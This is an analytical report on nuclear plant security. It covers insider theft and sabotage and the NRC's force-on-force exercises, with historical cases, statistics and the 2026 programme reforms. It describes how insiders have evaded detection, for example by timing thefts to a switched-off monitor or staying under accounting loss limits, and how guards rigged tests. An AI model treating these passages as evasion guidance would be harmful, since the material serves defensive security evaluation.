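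The course's example is sabotage from a reactor's control room. The stages combine as sensors on a path do. The last column shows what remains if detection during the act comes too late.

| Group | Entering the protected area | Entering the control room | During the sabotage | Combined | Without the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Operator | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
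| Technician | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Guard | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Visitor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The manager and the guard have the same combined score, but colleagues would probably stop the guard at the control-room door, while they would detect the manager only once the sabotage had begun. According to the course, the chance of detection is a fair estimate of P_E for theft, because a thief still has to carry the material out past alerted guards. For sabotage, guards may arrive too late, so the analyst has to ask whether operators could limit the damage.

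The scores can rest on opinion. Trainees may rate a measure in words and then convert "very high" to 0.9 and "very low" to 0.1, so a score of 0.995 can come from just three judgments. The ranking of the groups is therefore more trustworthy than the scores. The course also warns analysts not to create "super-insiders", employees with every key and every skill, because no site could pass a test against them.

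### Many small thefts

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in which an insider takes the whole amount at once, from protracted theft, in which the insider repeatedly takes a little. Suppose a thief needs 20 removals to collect a useful quantity, and each has a 5 percent chance of detection. The chance of escaping detection all 20 times is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance of being detected at least once is 64 percent. Even a weak check is therefore worth having if the thief must pass it often enough. As with an outside attack, detection must be timely, which here means before the thief has the full quantity.

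Stealing the material in smaller amounts doesn't necessarily help the thief. If each of 40 removals has a 2.5 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is still 64 percent. But an instrument that can't register the smaller amount doesn't increase the chance of detection, however often the thief passes it.

The 64 percent figure also assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose half of all thieves use a method with a 10 percent risk of detection each time, and the other half use one that the checks never detect. The average risk per removal is still 5 percent, but the cumulative chance of detection over 20 removals is only 44 percent, and it can never exceed 50 percent. In the extreme case, one thief in twenty is certain to be detected on the first removal and the others are never detected, so 20 removals are no riskier than one.

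Insiders can create this dependence by choosing when to steal. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian institute with two radiation monitors on the way out of its vault. On Thursdays, staff switched off the more sensitive one because work in the next building set it off, and every insider knew this. A monitor that detects 6.25 percent of thefts on four working days and none on the fifth detects 5 percent on average, but it never detects a thief who steals only on the fifth.

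Dependence can also help the defenders, if one odd reading leads staff to check the next more closely. The IAEA recommends investigating minor signals together, because they may form a pattern that isn't visible in any one of them.

### Accounting for the material

Material accounting compares the amount that should be on site with the amount that staff can find and measure. It complements the exit monitors because small losses add up between inventories. Its weakness is that plants have to accept small differences, since measurements are never exact and some material sticks in the equipment.

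At the Chepetsk plant in Russia, according to the training course, employees stole low-enriched uranium and hid the thefts within the 4 percent loss that an accounting rule allowed. Security agents seized 140 kilograms in 1992, and an inventory then found 300 kilograms missing. The repeated losses should have been a clue, because random measurement error alone would produce losses in ten balances in a row only about once in a thousand times. But normal processing also causes repeated losses, so accountants have to know how large those are before they can recognize a theft.

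Accounting can also detect a theft accurately but late. On a Friday night in January 1979, a temporary worker took two containers holding about 145 pounds of low-enriched uranium oxide from General Electric's fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. On Monday the plant manager found a letter demanding $100,000. While the manager was checking it, the plant's accounting system independently reported the containers missing, but by then they had been off the site all weekend. The FBI arrested the worker that Thursday, and a court imposed a 15-year sentence.

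### Vetting, pairs and divided duties

Vetting is meant to identify dangerous employees before they act. According to the course, an FBI background investigation costs more than $10,000. People in the most sensitive American jobs also have yearly medical and psychological examinations and may face random drug tests, and their supervisors watch for changes in behaviour. None of this appears in P_E, because vetting reduces how often people attack. The IAEA thinks such measures can be effective but concedes that their effect is hard to quantify.

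Bunn and Sagan argue against relying on vetting alone. The man who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Russia's Luch plant in 1992 had been a trusted employee for many years. Another man worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, and Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had made militant remarks to fellow workers, but apparently none of them reported it.

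The two-person rule adds a way to catch an insider in the act. Nobody may be alone with the most sensitive material or equipment. Both people must be able to see each other and know enough to recognize a wrong move. The IAEA advises managers to rotate the pairs, because friends grow complacent.

Separation of duties works more like delay. If one worker moves material and another has to approve the transfer, a thief must recruit the second person or depart from normal duties. Either step takes time and gives others a chance to notice. Locks and restraints on the material also help against insiders, but only where people or sensors monitor them.

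Both measures are weaker against conspirators. If one employee in a thousand were willing to steal, both members of a random pair would be willing only one time in a million, but accomplices seek each other out and outsiders can coerce honest people. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by holding hostage the families of the two managers needed to open its vault. Bunn and Sagan add that about 10 percent of the crimes in one database involved several insiders, yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey rated such conspiracies as highly credible.

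### Doel, 2014

The costliest recent case, at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, is still unsolved. On 5 August 2014, 65,000 litres of lubricating oil drained from the reactor's steam turbine in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The reactor shut down automatically. Somebody had opened a drain line by hand, and the Belgian regulator concluded that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention" (Nuclear Engineering International, 2014). The regulator suspected a worker (World Nuclear News, *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*, 2014).

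Business Recorder reported that the repair cost about 30 million euros and kept the reactor out of service for four and a half months, and that prosecutors would neither confirm nor rule out terrorism. The regulator imposed stricter security on every Belgian nuclear power station, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. The investigation ended inconclusively after seven years.

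The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the damage released no radiation, so an analysis of target sets would have left it out. The saboteur apparently needed only ordinary access and knowledge of the valves. Investigators had a short list of people who could have been there but could not establish who did it, so fear of punishment may be a weaker deterrent than managers hope.

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from cases like these, in nuclear plants and elsewhere. Some concern complacent managers, who assume that insiders are another organization's problem, that background checks are enough, that colleagues will report warning signs, and that staff follow the rules. Others concern design. A site should not depend on any one measure, should expect insiders to know its defences and to conspire, and should be ready to limit the damage if they succeed. The analysis should also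 cover disgruntled employees and merely careless ones. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) turned the lessons into teaching material for Sandia's course.

### Can anyone test protection against insiders?

Testers can check individual parts of the defence against insiders. An expert at Livermore told Bunn about carrying a radioactive sample through a portal monitor five times. The monitor missed it three times, although its makers had been confident it would detect the sample. The IAEA also wants operators to test whether staff follow procedures, and whether the procedures would be good enough if staff followed them.

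When the attacker is an employee, it is hard to test whether colleagues would notice and speak up. Bunn and Sagan consider realistic tests very difficult because a surprise test could compromise safety or put the testers at risk, while staff who know about a test don't behave normally. Guards have learned the plans for mock attacks in advance, and a staged theft would be even harder to keep secret among people who work together every day.

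Low detection rates also take many trials to measure. If each removal had a 5 percent chance of detection, there would be a 36 percent chance that 20 trial thefts all went undetected, and a tester could easily conclude that the detection rate was zero. Measuring the rate to within two percentage points would take about 450 trials. Sites are unlikely to run that many, so a figure like 5 percent in a calculation of protracted theft will usually be somebody's judgement.

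The IAEA doesn't expect operators to evaluate every possible conspiracy, because there are too many combinations of people with different access, authority and knowledge. It suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult, such as surveillance and divided duties. This gives the operator an opinion about those measures, but not the probability that they would stop a particular pair of employees.

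## How is a force-on-force exercise run, and how often do defenders lose?

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005, requires the NRC to evaluate security at the sites it selects "not less often than once every 3 years". The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises, which are staged raids that simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable. The NRC must also reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the result.

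### An inspection in 2025

The NRC ran 18 of these inspections in 2025, 17 at power stations and one at a fuel plant, and planned two mock attacks for each. A power-station inspection normally takes 393 hours of inspectors' time, more than four times as much as any other routine security inspection, according to King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations. It runs in this order:

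1. Notice. The NRC tells the plant's owner that the inspection is coming, partly for safety and partly so that the owner can schedule two sets of guards.
2. Planning week. Inspectors tour the site, note how many guards there are and where they stand, and study the owner's written strategy. They then try out attacks in tabletop drills on a mock-up of the plant, and discuss what the police and other outside agencies would do.
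3. Scenarios. The inspectors write the attacks, aiming at weaknesses they think they have found. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command advise them. The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed plan, which the inspectors approve.
4. A gap of two weeks. The attackers rehearse. The owner's staff receive the plan and work out how to simulate whatever nobody can do for real. They also prepare the schedules for the controllers, who referee the exercise. The owner can object that a scenario is unrealistic, lacks detail or goes beyond the design basis threat.
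5. Exercise week. One set of guards fights the mock attackers while the normal security force goes on protecting the plant.
6. Critique. The owner's staff review their own performance. The inspectors judge both the exercise and the review, and check that the plant has recorded each fault for correction. If a fault is serious, the plant takes temporary measures at once.

Some of the plant's staff therefore know the attack plan in advance, and the exercise depends on them keeping it secret from the guards.

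Industry also manages the attackers. According to NRC background material from 2026, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, runs one of the two teams for power stations, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run the other. Team members must meet NRC standards for fitness, tactics and firearms, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, and the NRC controls the design of the exercise. NRC inspectors and the military advisers also watch the teams for conflicts of interest.

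Both sides fire blanks from weapons fitted with laser transmitters, and sensors on each person register the hits. The NRC obtains this gear through the Energy Department, which developed the standard for testing and calibrating it. Attackers only pretend to blow up or wreck equipment.

### Scoring

The NRC sorted the 2025 exercises into four categories. The examples in the table use the invented plant and assume that the attackers' target set is its two cooling pumps, A and B.

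| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carry out the site's approved strategy and protect the target set | They stop the attackers before either pump is lost |
| Marginal | The guards save the target set as a whole, but the attackers "destroy" part of it first | Pump A is lost, and the guards stop the attackers on the way to pump B |
| Ineffective | The attackers "destroy" or disable everything in the target set | Both pumps are lost |
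| Indeterminate | Something distorts the exercise so badly that nobody can judge the outcome | The controllers make serious mistakes in running the exercise |

Guards can beat the attackers and still get an indeterminate result if they used methods that the site's strategy did not include or that conflicted with their training. The rule is sensible because an improvised win is weak evidence that the strategy works.

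An ineffective exercise results in a "Green" finding, the lowest of four grades. The NRC defines Green as very low security significance, even though the same attack, if real, would probably have caused serious damage to the fuel. King's paper treats Green as the standard consequence of an ineffective exercise, so the grade is a poor measure of how badly the guards did. The owner must correct the fault, after which the NRC takes no further action.

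The NRC is replacing this scoring. In April 2026 its commissioners approved a new way of describing results and decided that, after the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC would observe exercises run by the plants instead of running its own (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

### Smaller tests

Between NRC visits, each plant runs its own exercise every year, along with smaller drills in which guards practise responding to an attack. In 2014 the NRC cut the exercises it runs from three per inspection to two, and since then it has also observed one of each plant's own exercises per cycle.

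Other tests cover one function at a time, such as whether a sensor detects an intruder or whether a guard searches a bag. In 2025, NRC inspectors completed 15 reviews of the performance, testing and maintenance of security equipment at power stations and recorded one fault. Owners also report how much of the time their intrusion-detection systems are available, the only security measurement among the NRC's regular performance indicators.

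The NRC has long been unsure how much of this testing it should do itself. Under 1992 guidance, inspectors were to request only equipment tests that the plant's security plan specified or that the plant normally ran. In 1994 the NRC added tests by its headquarters staff and contractors in every fourth inspection cycle. The NRC's 1998 *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* suggested that plants go back to doing the testing while the NRC watched.

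Small tests are easy to repeat many times, but they can't show how the parts of a defense work together. For example, NRC inspectors watching force-on-force exercises have told plants to improve how their guards move and identify targets, because guards were at risk of shooting each other. A test of marksmanship or response time would not have revealed that risk.

### The Energy Department and other countries

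The Energy Department has its own programme for the weapons plants and laboratories. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) compared it with the NRC's and found it more demanding in several ways. The department's rules required a yearly exercise at every site, whereas the NRC had been holding one at each power station about every eight years. The attackers were guards from across the department's sites who had trained in offensive tactics. Exercises included everything in the design basis threat and often went beyond it. A site could strengthen its defences before an exercise but had to keep the improvements afterwards, and inspectors came back to check.

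The NRC's inspectors write new attack scenarios for each visit, while the department's assessors pick one from a catalogue for that site. The site's own vulnerability assessment team writes the catalogue and a federal security official approves it, so the exercise tests defenders against attacks that the analysts have already thought of. A scoring matrix limits how many of the threat's features a single scenario can combine. A separate part of the department, the Office of Enterprise Assessments, carries out the assessments, so the officials who run the weapons sites don't grade their own sites.

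GAO compared the two agencies' methods but gave no figures for how often the department's guards lost. In NRC's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999), NRC security specialist David Orrik said at least six countries, including Germany, Japan, Russia and Ukraine, were copying some or all of the NRC's approach.

### The first programme, 1991 to 2001

The NRC's earlier exercises were called Operational Safeguards Response Evaluations, or OSREs. Plant owners took part voluntarily and supplied both the attackers and the guards. Orrik, who had taken part in 56 of the first 58 evaluations, told the commissioners in May 1999 that 47 percent of plants had shown significant security weaknesses.

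The figure comes from 27 of 57 plants, and NRC officials disagreed about what it meant. Orrik counted a plant if the attackers had realistically reached a critical target set and simulated sabotaging it. They had done so about 40 times in all. NRC (1999), a letter from the agency's chairman to a member of Congress, also reports weaknesses at 27 plants but attributes only some of them to attackers reaching vital equipment. Richard Rosano, the head of the NRC's reactor safeguards section, thought only 6 or 7 percent of plants, or about four, had significant vulnerabilities.

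Much of the gap between Orrik and Rosano comes from judging the attacks at different stages. The evaluators ended an exercise when the attackers reached their target, and had no authority to consider what happened next. Rosano gave credit for what operators and backup safety systems might have done afterwards. Orrik accepted that some of the simulated attacks would very likely not have released much radiation, but said that others inevitably would have. The 47 percent figure is therefore a fair measure of how often guards failed to protect the equipment, but it overstates how often an attack would have led to a meltdown. It is also the better figure to compare with recent results, because the NRC still scores an exercise by what happens to the target set.

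The losing plants received no notices of violation, because their guards had done what their security plans required. The 1998 panel found that most plants complied with their plans without necessarily being able to defeat the design basis threat. GAO had found much the same gap between compliance and security in 1973. The losing plants' usual weaknesses were too few guards and a poor strategy for using them. The NRC's chairman wrote that the owners had corrected all the weaknesses.

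The NRC cancelled the programme in 1998, with 11 plants still to visit, to save money and reduce the burden on owners. Senior managers had approved the cancellation as part of the budget, without a vote by the commissioners. Orrik and several colleagues filed formal objections. That November the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) quoted Orrik as saying that one team had simulated sabotaging "enough equipment to cause a core melt". The chairman reinstated the programme, which ran until the NRC suspended it after the attacks of September 2001. A redesigned version began in late 2004, and the 2005 law made it compulsory.

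GAO later read the reports on all 80 evaluations, which covered 68 sites, 12 of them twice.

| Defences during the evaluation, according to the reports | Evaluations | Lost at least one exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than usual (extra guards, training, barriers or defensive positions) | 45 | 10 (22 percent) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54 percent) |
| All | 80 | 29 (36 percent) |

The table suggests that preparing for the test more than halved the risk of losing. But the reports were incomplete. They recorded extra guards in only 11 evaluations, while an NRC official told GAO that plants had used them in 52 of the first 55, with 80 percent more guards on average than their plans specified. If the official was right, at least seven of the 35 plants in the second row also had extra guards, and perhaps many more did. These data therefore don't show how an ordinary shift would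 have done, though it would probably have done worse than the totals.

The totals are also hard to reconcile with Orrik's. If 27 of the first 57 plants had lost an exercise, only two of the remaining 23 evaluations could have ended in a loss. Either the plants improved very quickly or Orrik and GAO counted losses differently.

### Results since 2018

According to the NRC's annual reports to Congress, the number of ineffective exercises each year from 2018 to 2025 was 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2. All eight exercises resulted in Green findings. The *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023 and the 2024 and 2025 reports allow a fuller count for the last complete three-year cycle.

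| Year | Inspections | Exercises | Effective | Marginal | Indeterminate | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 19 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 33 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 55 | 106 | 97 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The NRC cancelled three more exercises in 2025, two because of bad weather and one because Congress had not passed a budget. It also postponed the whole inspection at the River Bend plant to early 2026.

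The defenders lost 2 of 33 exercises in 2025, or 6 percent, and 3 of 106 over the cycle, or just under 3 percent. With numbers this small, the rise from zero losses in 2024 to two in 2025 isn't evidence that defenders got worse. If losses averaged one a year and came at random, about a third of years would have none and about a quarter would have two or more. Given three losses in 106 exercises, the true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 8 percent.

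The failure rate is higher when counted by plant, since a plant fails if it loses either exercise. The two losses in 2025 were at one or two of the 18 sites, a rate of 6 or 11 percent. The NRC withholds the names of the losing plants and the details of the exercises, so outsiders can't tell whether one site lost both or two sites lost one each. Lyman (2026), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year, which fits a year with one or two losses. Two of the last eight years had no losses, so the average is probably near the bottom of Lyman's range.

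Guards lost none of the exercises in 2024, but inspectors still recorded ten faults during force-on-force inspections at power stations.

### How much have the defenders improved?

The 47 percent figure from the 1990s and the 3 percent figure from recent years are not directly comparable, because the first is a rate per plant and the second is a rate per exercise. An OSRE also gave a plant more chances to lose, because it tested four target sets, while a recent inspection had two exercises. The table assumes that each of the four target sets meant a separate mock attack.

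| Measure | 1991–1998 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites tested | 57 | 55 |
| Mock attacks lost | About 40 of 228 (18 percent) | 3 of 106 (3 percent) |
| Sites that lost at least once | 27 (47 percent) | 2 or 3 (4 or 5 percent) |
| Chance that a site would lose at least one of four attacks | 47 percent | About 11 percent |

The last figure assumes that every recent exercise had the same 3 percent chance of a loss. The second and fourth rows are fairer comparisons, and they show losses becoming four to six times rarer, compared with nine times or more in the third row.

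The guards very probably got better at defeating the attacks that the NRC stages. The drop is far too large to be luck, and easier tests are not an obvious explanation, because several changes made the exercises harder. In November 2000 the NRC stopped letting owners add guards or barriers for the exercises. In 2003 it issued a tougher design basis threat, and the new programme replaced amateur attackers and rubber guns with trained teams and lasers.

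How much better they would do against real attackers is less certain. Owners have good reason to prepare for the test itself. Samuel Collins, a senior NRC manager, told the commissioners in 1999 that plants were hiring consultants to help them rehearse and copying what had worked at other sites. Some of the resulting improvement may be real, but some could be skill at exercises. The guards also know roughly when to expect the mock attack.

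The average also gives little information about any one plant. A site whose guards would lose one exercise in five still has a 64 percent chance of winning both exercises of its inspection. If eight of the 55 sites were that weak and the other 47 never lost, the expected number of losses in a cycle would be 8 × 2 × 0.2, or about three, which is the number the NRC recorded. Three losses would also be unsurprising if every site had a 3 percent chance of losing each exercise. Only people with access to the NRC's non-public results can tell these cases apart, by checking whether the same sites lose in one cycle after another.

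## How far can the result of a staged attack be trusted?

Guards lost only 3 of the 106 mock attacks that the NRC ran from 2023 to 2025. But they knew roughly when to expect each attack, and their opponents fired blanks and stopped when a referee told them to. Critics have found several reasons to think these conditions help the guards, who might therefore do worse in a real attack.

### Notice and extra preparation

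In the 1990s, plant owners could have up to 12 months' notice of an evaluation, according to GAO's 2003 review of the NRC's programme. Extra guards and barriers helped many of them to win, but owners could remove these additions once the evaluators left, because the NRC could enforce only the written security plan, which didn't include them.

Only eight evaluations took place under the NRC's ban on such additions before the programme stopped. The NRC objected strongly to GAO's draft. On 7 August 2003, one of its commissioners complained on its behalf that the draft lacked an "appropriately balanced or very useful perspective". The agency's main objection was that GAO had studied the past. GAO answered that the NRC had suspended its old exercises and, apart from a few pilots, had nothing settled to replace them.

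The programme that began in 2004 dealt with much of GAO's criticism, but plants still get advance notice of exercises. From 2027 they will have three weeks instead of two between the inspectors' planning visit and the exercise, a change the NRC made after comments from outside stakeholders. The extra week may help staff prepare better simulations, but it also leaves more time for the attack plan to leak.

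Advance notice also means that an exercise can't show how alert the guards are on an ordinary night. GAO describes one guard whom an NRC inspector found asleep for more than half an hour, and another who falsified logs to show that he had checked vital doors when he was elsewhere in the plant. Both would presumably have been alert and at their posts if they had been expecting a mock attack.

### Blanks, time-outs and simulated explosives

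An exercise artificiality is any feature of a staged attack that a real one would not have. In the 1990s, most participants carried rubber guns, and the referees had to judge who had shot whom. Referees at one plant reported that they could not tell when anyone had "fired" or whether the shot had hit. Laser equipment removed most of that guesswork, but King still accepts that time-outs and simulations can skew a result.

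The artificial conditions of a staged attack could skew its result either way. A time-out gives the guards a chance to think and the attackers a rest. People on both sides may take risks that they would avoid if the bullets were real. Running more exercises doesn't correct an error that is the same each time. Suppose that guards who would win 80 percent of real fights win 95 percent of staged ones, because the pauses help them. A hundred exercises would give a fairly precise estimate of the 95 percent but wouldn't reveal that the real figure is 80.

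In 2026 the NRC's staff decided to stop live testing of certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. The industry agreed, having found that testing them took a lot of effort and often gave an indeterminate result. Other inspections are supposed to cover these tactics. The change should make the remaining exercises more realistic, but a win will no longer be evidence about the dropped tactics. King's paper describes the drawback as a possible "perception" that exercises leave out part of the design basis threat, which would be true of live testing.

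### Attackers who work for the industry

Before 2001 the mock attackers were off-duty guards, guards from other plants, and managers. The guards had trained only in defence, and the managers had little training of any kind. GAO added that some of the attackers had an interest in losing, because a win for the defenders made the plant's security look adequate.

The trained team that replaced them in 2004 also had a conflict of interest. The Nuclear Energy Institute hired the security company Wackenhut to supply it, and Wackenhut also supplied the guards at many of the plants the team would attack. If its attackers did well, they would embarrass its own guards and their employers. The industry still manages the attackers, and under a 2019 decision more plant owners may form their own teams if the NRC approves them.

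The NRC replies that its own inspectors write the attacks and watch the teams. The record of the 1990s gives this some support. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that the NRC provided the attackers then, but GAO found that the plants' owners did. Those attackers were amateurs, yet they still exposed weaknesses at 27 of the first 57 plants. So attackers with a stake in the result can still succeed, at least when somebody independent chooses the plan. Defences were also weaker then, which limits what the comparison can prove.

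The Energy Department has separated the roles further. According to a Department of Energy (2025) manual, the department's Composite Adversary Team supports the office that independently assesses its sites.

### The test at Y-12

The best-documented case of a compromised exercise comes from the Energy Department. A live test at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee cost between $50,000 and $85,000 in 2003, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and staged only a few to check the results. On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four staged attacks. The simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. Even if they had a 20 percent chance of winning each of those two, they would have won both only one time in 25. The site's federal manager became suspicious and eventually called in the department's inspector general.

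The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. The investigators watched the simulations too and saw that certain early events would identify which attack was under way. After the first attack, word of the order of the other three also spread among the guards. The investigators concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

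The site had staged the test to get realistic data for its security plan. If the manager had been less suspicious, analysts could have concluded that their simulation was too harsh and adjusted it to match a result that came partly from a leak.

The investigators then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar behaviour going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, parked trucks where the defenders would need cover, and replaced weaker guards with better ones. Some guards had disabled their laser sensors so that hits did not register.

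The investigators found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and two employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They suggested that a guard might mistake training for a tip about a test, because both concentrated on the site's weakest points. That could explain some of the stories, but hardly the disabled sensors.

The guards' employer, again Wackenhut, had helped plan the tests that its own guards took, and its fee depended partly on performance. The inspector general recommended stronger barriers between the planners and the guards, and the department agreed. Even so, in August 2012, while federal inspectors were examining Y-12 after a break-in, the guards' supervisors there obtained a written test of the guards' knowledge before the guards took it. The supervisors said they had not noticed the heading, which identified it as a test key. The inspector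 general found this "not to be credible", according to Oak Ridge Today, and the inspectors had to postpone and rewrite the test.

### Aircraft and drones

A win by the defenders is also evidence only about the kinds of attackers that the exercise represents. Lyman points out that the NRC has never required plants to defend against attacks by jets or drones. Attack by jet is a realistic threat. Lyman cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that al Qaeda's planners considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target but rejected it, partly because they wrongly thought the airspace was protected.

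But Lyman also says that there are no practical measures against a hijacked airliner, and the NRC reasons similarly. When it issued the tougher design basis threat of 2003, it called this the largest reasonable threat that "a regulated private guard force" should have to face under existing law. On this view, the government is responsible for defending against anything larger. This is a good answer for an airliner, which no company's guards could be expected to shoot down.

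That answer is weaker for small drones, which are cheap and easy to buy. A plant could win every exercise without anyone learning how its guards would cope with a drone. An NRC log records repeated drone sightings over or near American plants between September 2025 and March 2026, including one night when drones kept appearing above a site for more than two hours. The log doesn't show that anyone was planning an attack, and some reports may be mistakes, since guards who went to look sometimes saw nothing. The NRC takes part in a joint committee with the Defense Department and the Energy Department's weapons agency, and that committee has a working group on uncrewed systems.

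### What two wins prove

Even perfectly realistic exercises would be a small sample. If the guards' true chance of winning each exercise is p, they win two out of two with probability p². That probability is 5 percent when p is about 0.22, so at 95 percent confidence two wins rule out only true win rates below about 22 percent.

| Exercises, all won | Lowest true win rate compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence |
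|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 22 percent |
| 3 | 37 percent |
| 10 | 74 percent |
| 29 | 90 percent |
| 59 | 95 percent |

A plant's guards, its barriers and the official threat would all change several times before it could win 29 exercises in a row.

The calculation also treats the two exercises as independent, but they take place in the same week, at the same site, after the same preparation. If the second result always matched the first, the second win would add no evidence, and the limit would drop to 5 percent.

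This does not mean that a plant with two wins is likely to have a true win rate as low as 22 percent. Path calculations, tests of its sensors and doors, and the good record of other plants also support it, and most of the confidence in any one plant has to come from this separate evidence.

### Testing to find faults

A common reply is that exercises should not be treated as measurements. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, an older public summary, says that the exercises "are not pass/fail inspections" but the main way to evaluate and improve a plant's security.

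A loss for the guards is much more informative than a win. A single loss shows that they failed to stop an attack within the official threat, and the owner can start fixing the weakness the next day. The NRC's staff say that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not have found by reading a plant's plans.

Measuring how often guards lose takes many exercises, but finding faults requires attacks aimed at the right places. Suppose a plant has one serious weakness, and guards lose 80 percent of the exercises that exploit it. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of choosing an attack that exploits it, each exercise has a 40 percent chance of exposing the weakness, and two exercises have a 64 percent chance. So the choice of attack matters as much as the fight, and whoever chooses it largely decides what the exercise can reveal.

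The NRC doesn't consistently treat its exercises as a search for faults. Its staff stress weaknesses, but in the same material they claim that the exercises have "verified the effectiveness of integrated defenses" at the plants. An agency that cites successful defenses as proof of good security brings back the problems of small samples, which it avoids when it uses exercises only to find faults.

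### The changes of 2026

These questions became practical in February 2026, when the NRC's staff proposed to rewrite the programme. A month earlier, the agency had moved to a scheme of one exercise run by the NRC and one run by the plant's owner and watched by NRC inspectors. The commissioners accepted only part of the staff's proposal.

| | Staff proposal, February 2026 | Commission's decision, April 2026 |
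|---|---|---|
| Exercises in the 2026–2028 cycle | Two run by the NRC in a single inspection | One run by the NRC, plus inspection of one run by the licensee |
| "Effective" and "ineffective" labels | End them | Approved |
| Drafting the attack | Licensee may do it, and the NRC approves the result | Approved |
| Limit on the attack's complexity | Staff would adopt a scoring system | Staff did not ask for a vote |
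| After 2028 | No change proposed | NRC observes one exercise run by the licensee |

King argued for two exercises partly on statistical grounds. A single exercise may end quickly, test only one line of attack, or go wrong because of something artificial about the exercise, and then inspectors have to come back. Some in the industry called a second exercise a step backwards because the scheme that had just begun required only one from the NRC. The commissioners kept the requirement at one.

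Under the new drafting method, the NRC picks the target sets, the directions of attack and the features of the design basis threat to use. The licensee then writes the scenario, the attackers' detailed plan and the referees' schedule. King expects most if not all plants to choose this option. The NRC's time on an inspection would fall from 393 hours to about 144 with two exercises, or to about 208 if the NRC did the writing.

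The scoring system would limit how many features of the official threat one attack can combine. The industry is developing the method, and the staff will evaluate it before using it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the threat has ten features worth one point each and no attack may score more than six. Then 210 different combinations of features would reach the limit. A plant would face one or two of them in three years, and no plant would ever face all ten features in one staged attack.

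The staff want attacks to be challenging but reasonable for a private guard force, an idea they borrowed from the Energy Department. The NRC has limited its attacks before. Its exercises up to 2001 never tested the whole official threat, and the official who had run them told GAO this was because full-strength attacks would have defeated too many plants and the programme might not have survived. A cap is better than an unwritten limit because it is open and consistent. However, Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires exercises to simulate the threat "to the maximum extent practicable", so the NRC will have to explain why a higher score would be impracticable.

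### Learning or independence

The case for the changes is that pass-or-fail labels encourage the wrong behaviour. According to King, they have fostered a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over the scenarios. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, agrees in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and expects both sides to ask what they can learn once the labels are gone. He says that licensees "know their facilities better than we do" and can make the attacks more realistic. Plants would still have to record and correct their faults, and inspectors would still check a sample of the corrections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the revised security inspections will take about half the resources.

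Groom's point about knowledge is important. In the invented plant with one weakness, staff who knew about it and wanted to test it might choose the right attack nine times in ten. A single exercise would then have a 72 percent chance of exposing the weakness, which is better than the chance from two exercises written by inspectors. But if the staff wanted to avoid trouble and chose that attack one time in ten, the chance would be 8 percent. The staff also have no advantage in testing for weaknesses the owner doesn't know about, which are the ones that most need a test. They may share the blind spot of the colleagues who planned the defence.

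King supports the new method by comparing it with emergency drills, in which licensees already write the scenarios and look for their own mistakes. The comparison is imperfect, because a simulated pipe break involves no adversary trying to outwit the licensee.

Ending the labels also ends the only public count of losses. King's paper says that the annual report to Congress will no longer contain formal outcomes. Yet the commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they see "adverse trends". Such trends were hard to detect even when losses were counted. If the loss rate doubled from 3 to 6 percent, a three-year cycle of 106 exercises would produce a count high enough to stand out from chance a little under half the time, and a cycle of 55 exercises would do so about a quarter of the time.

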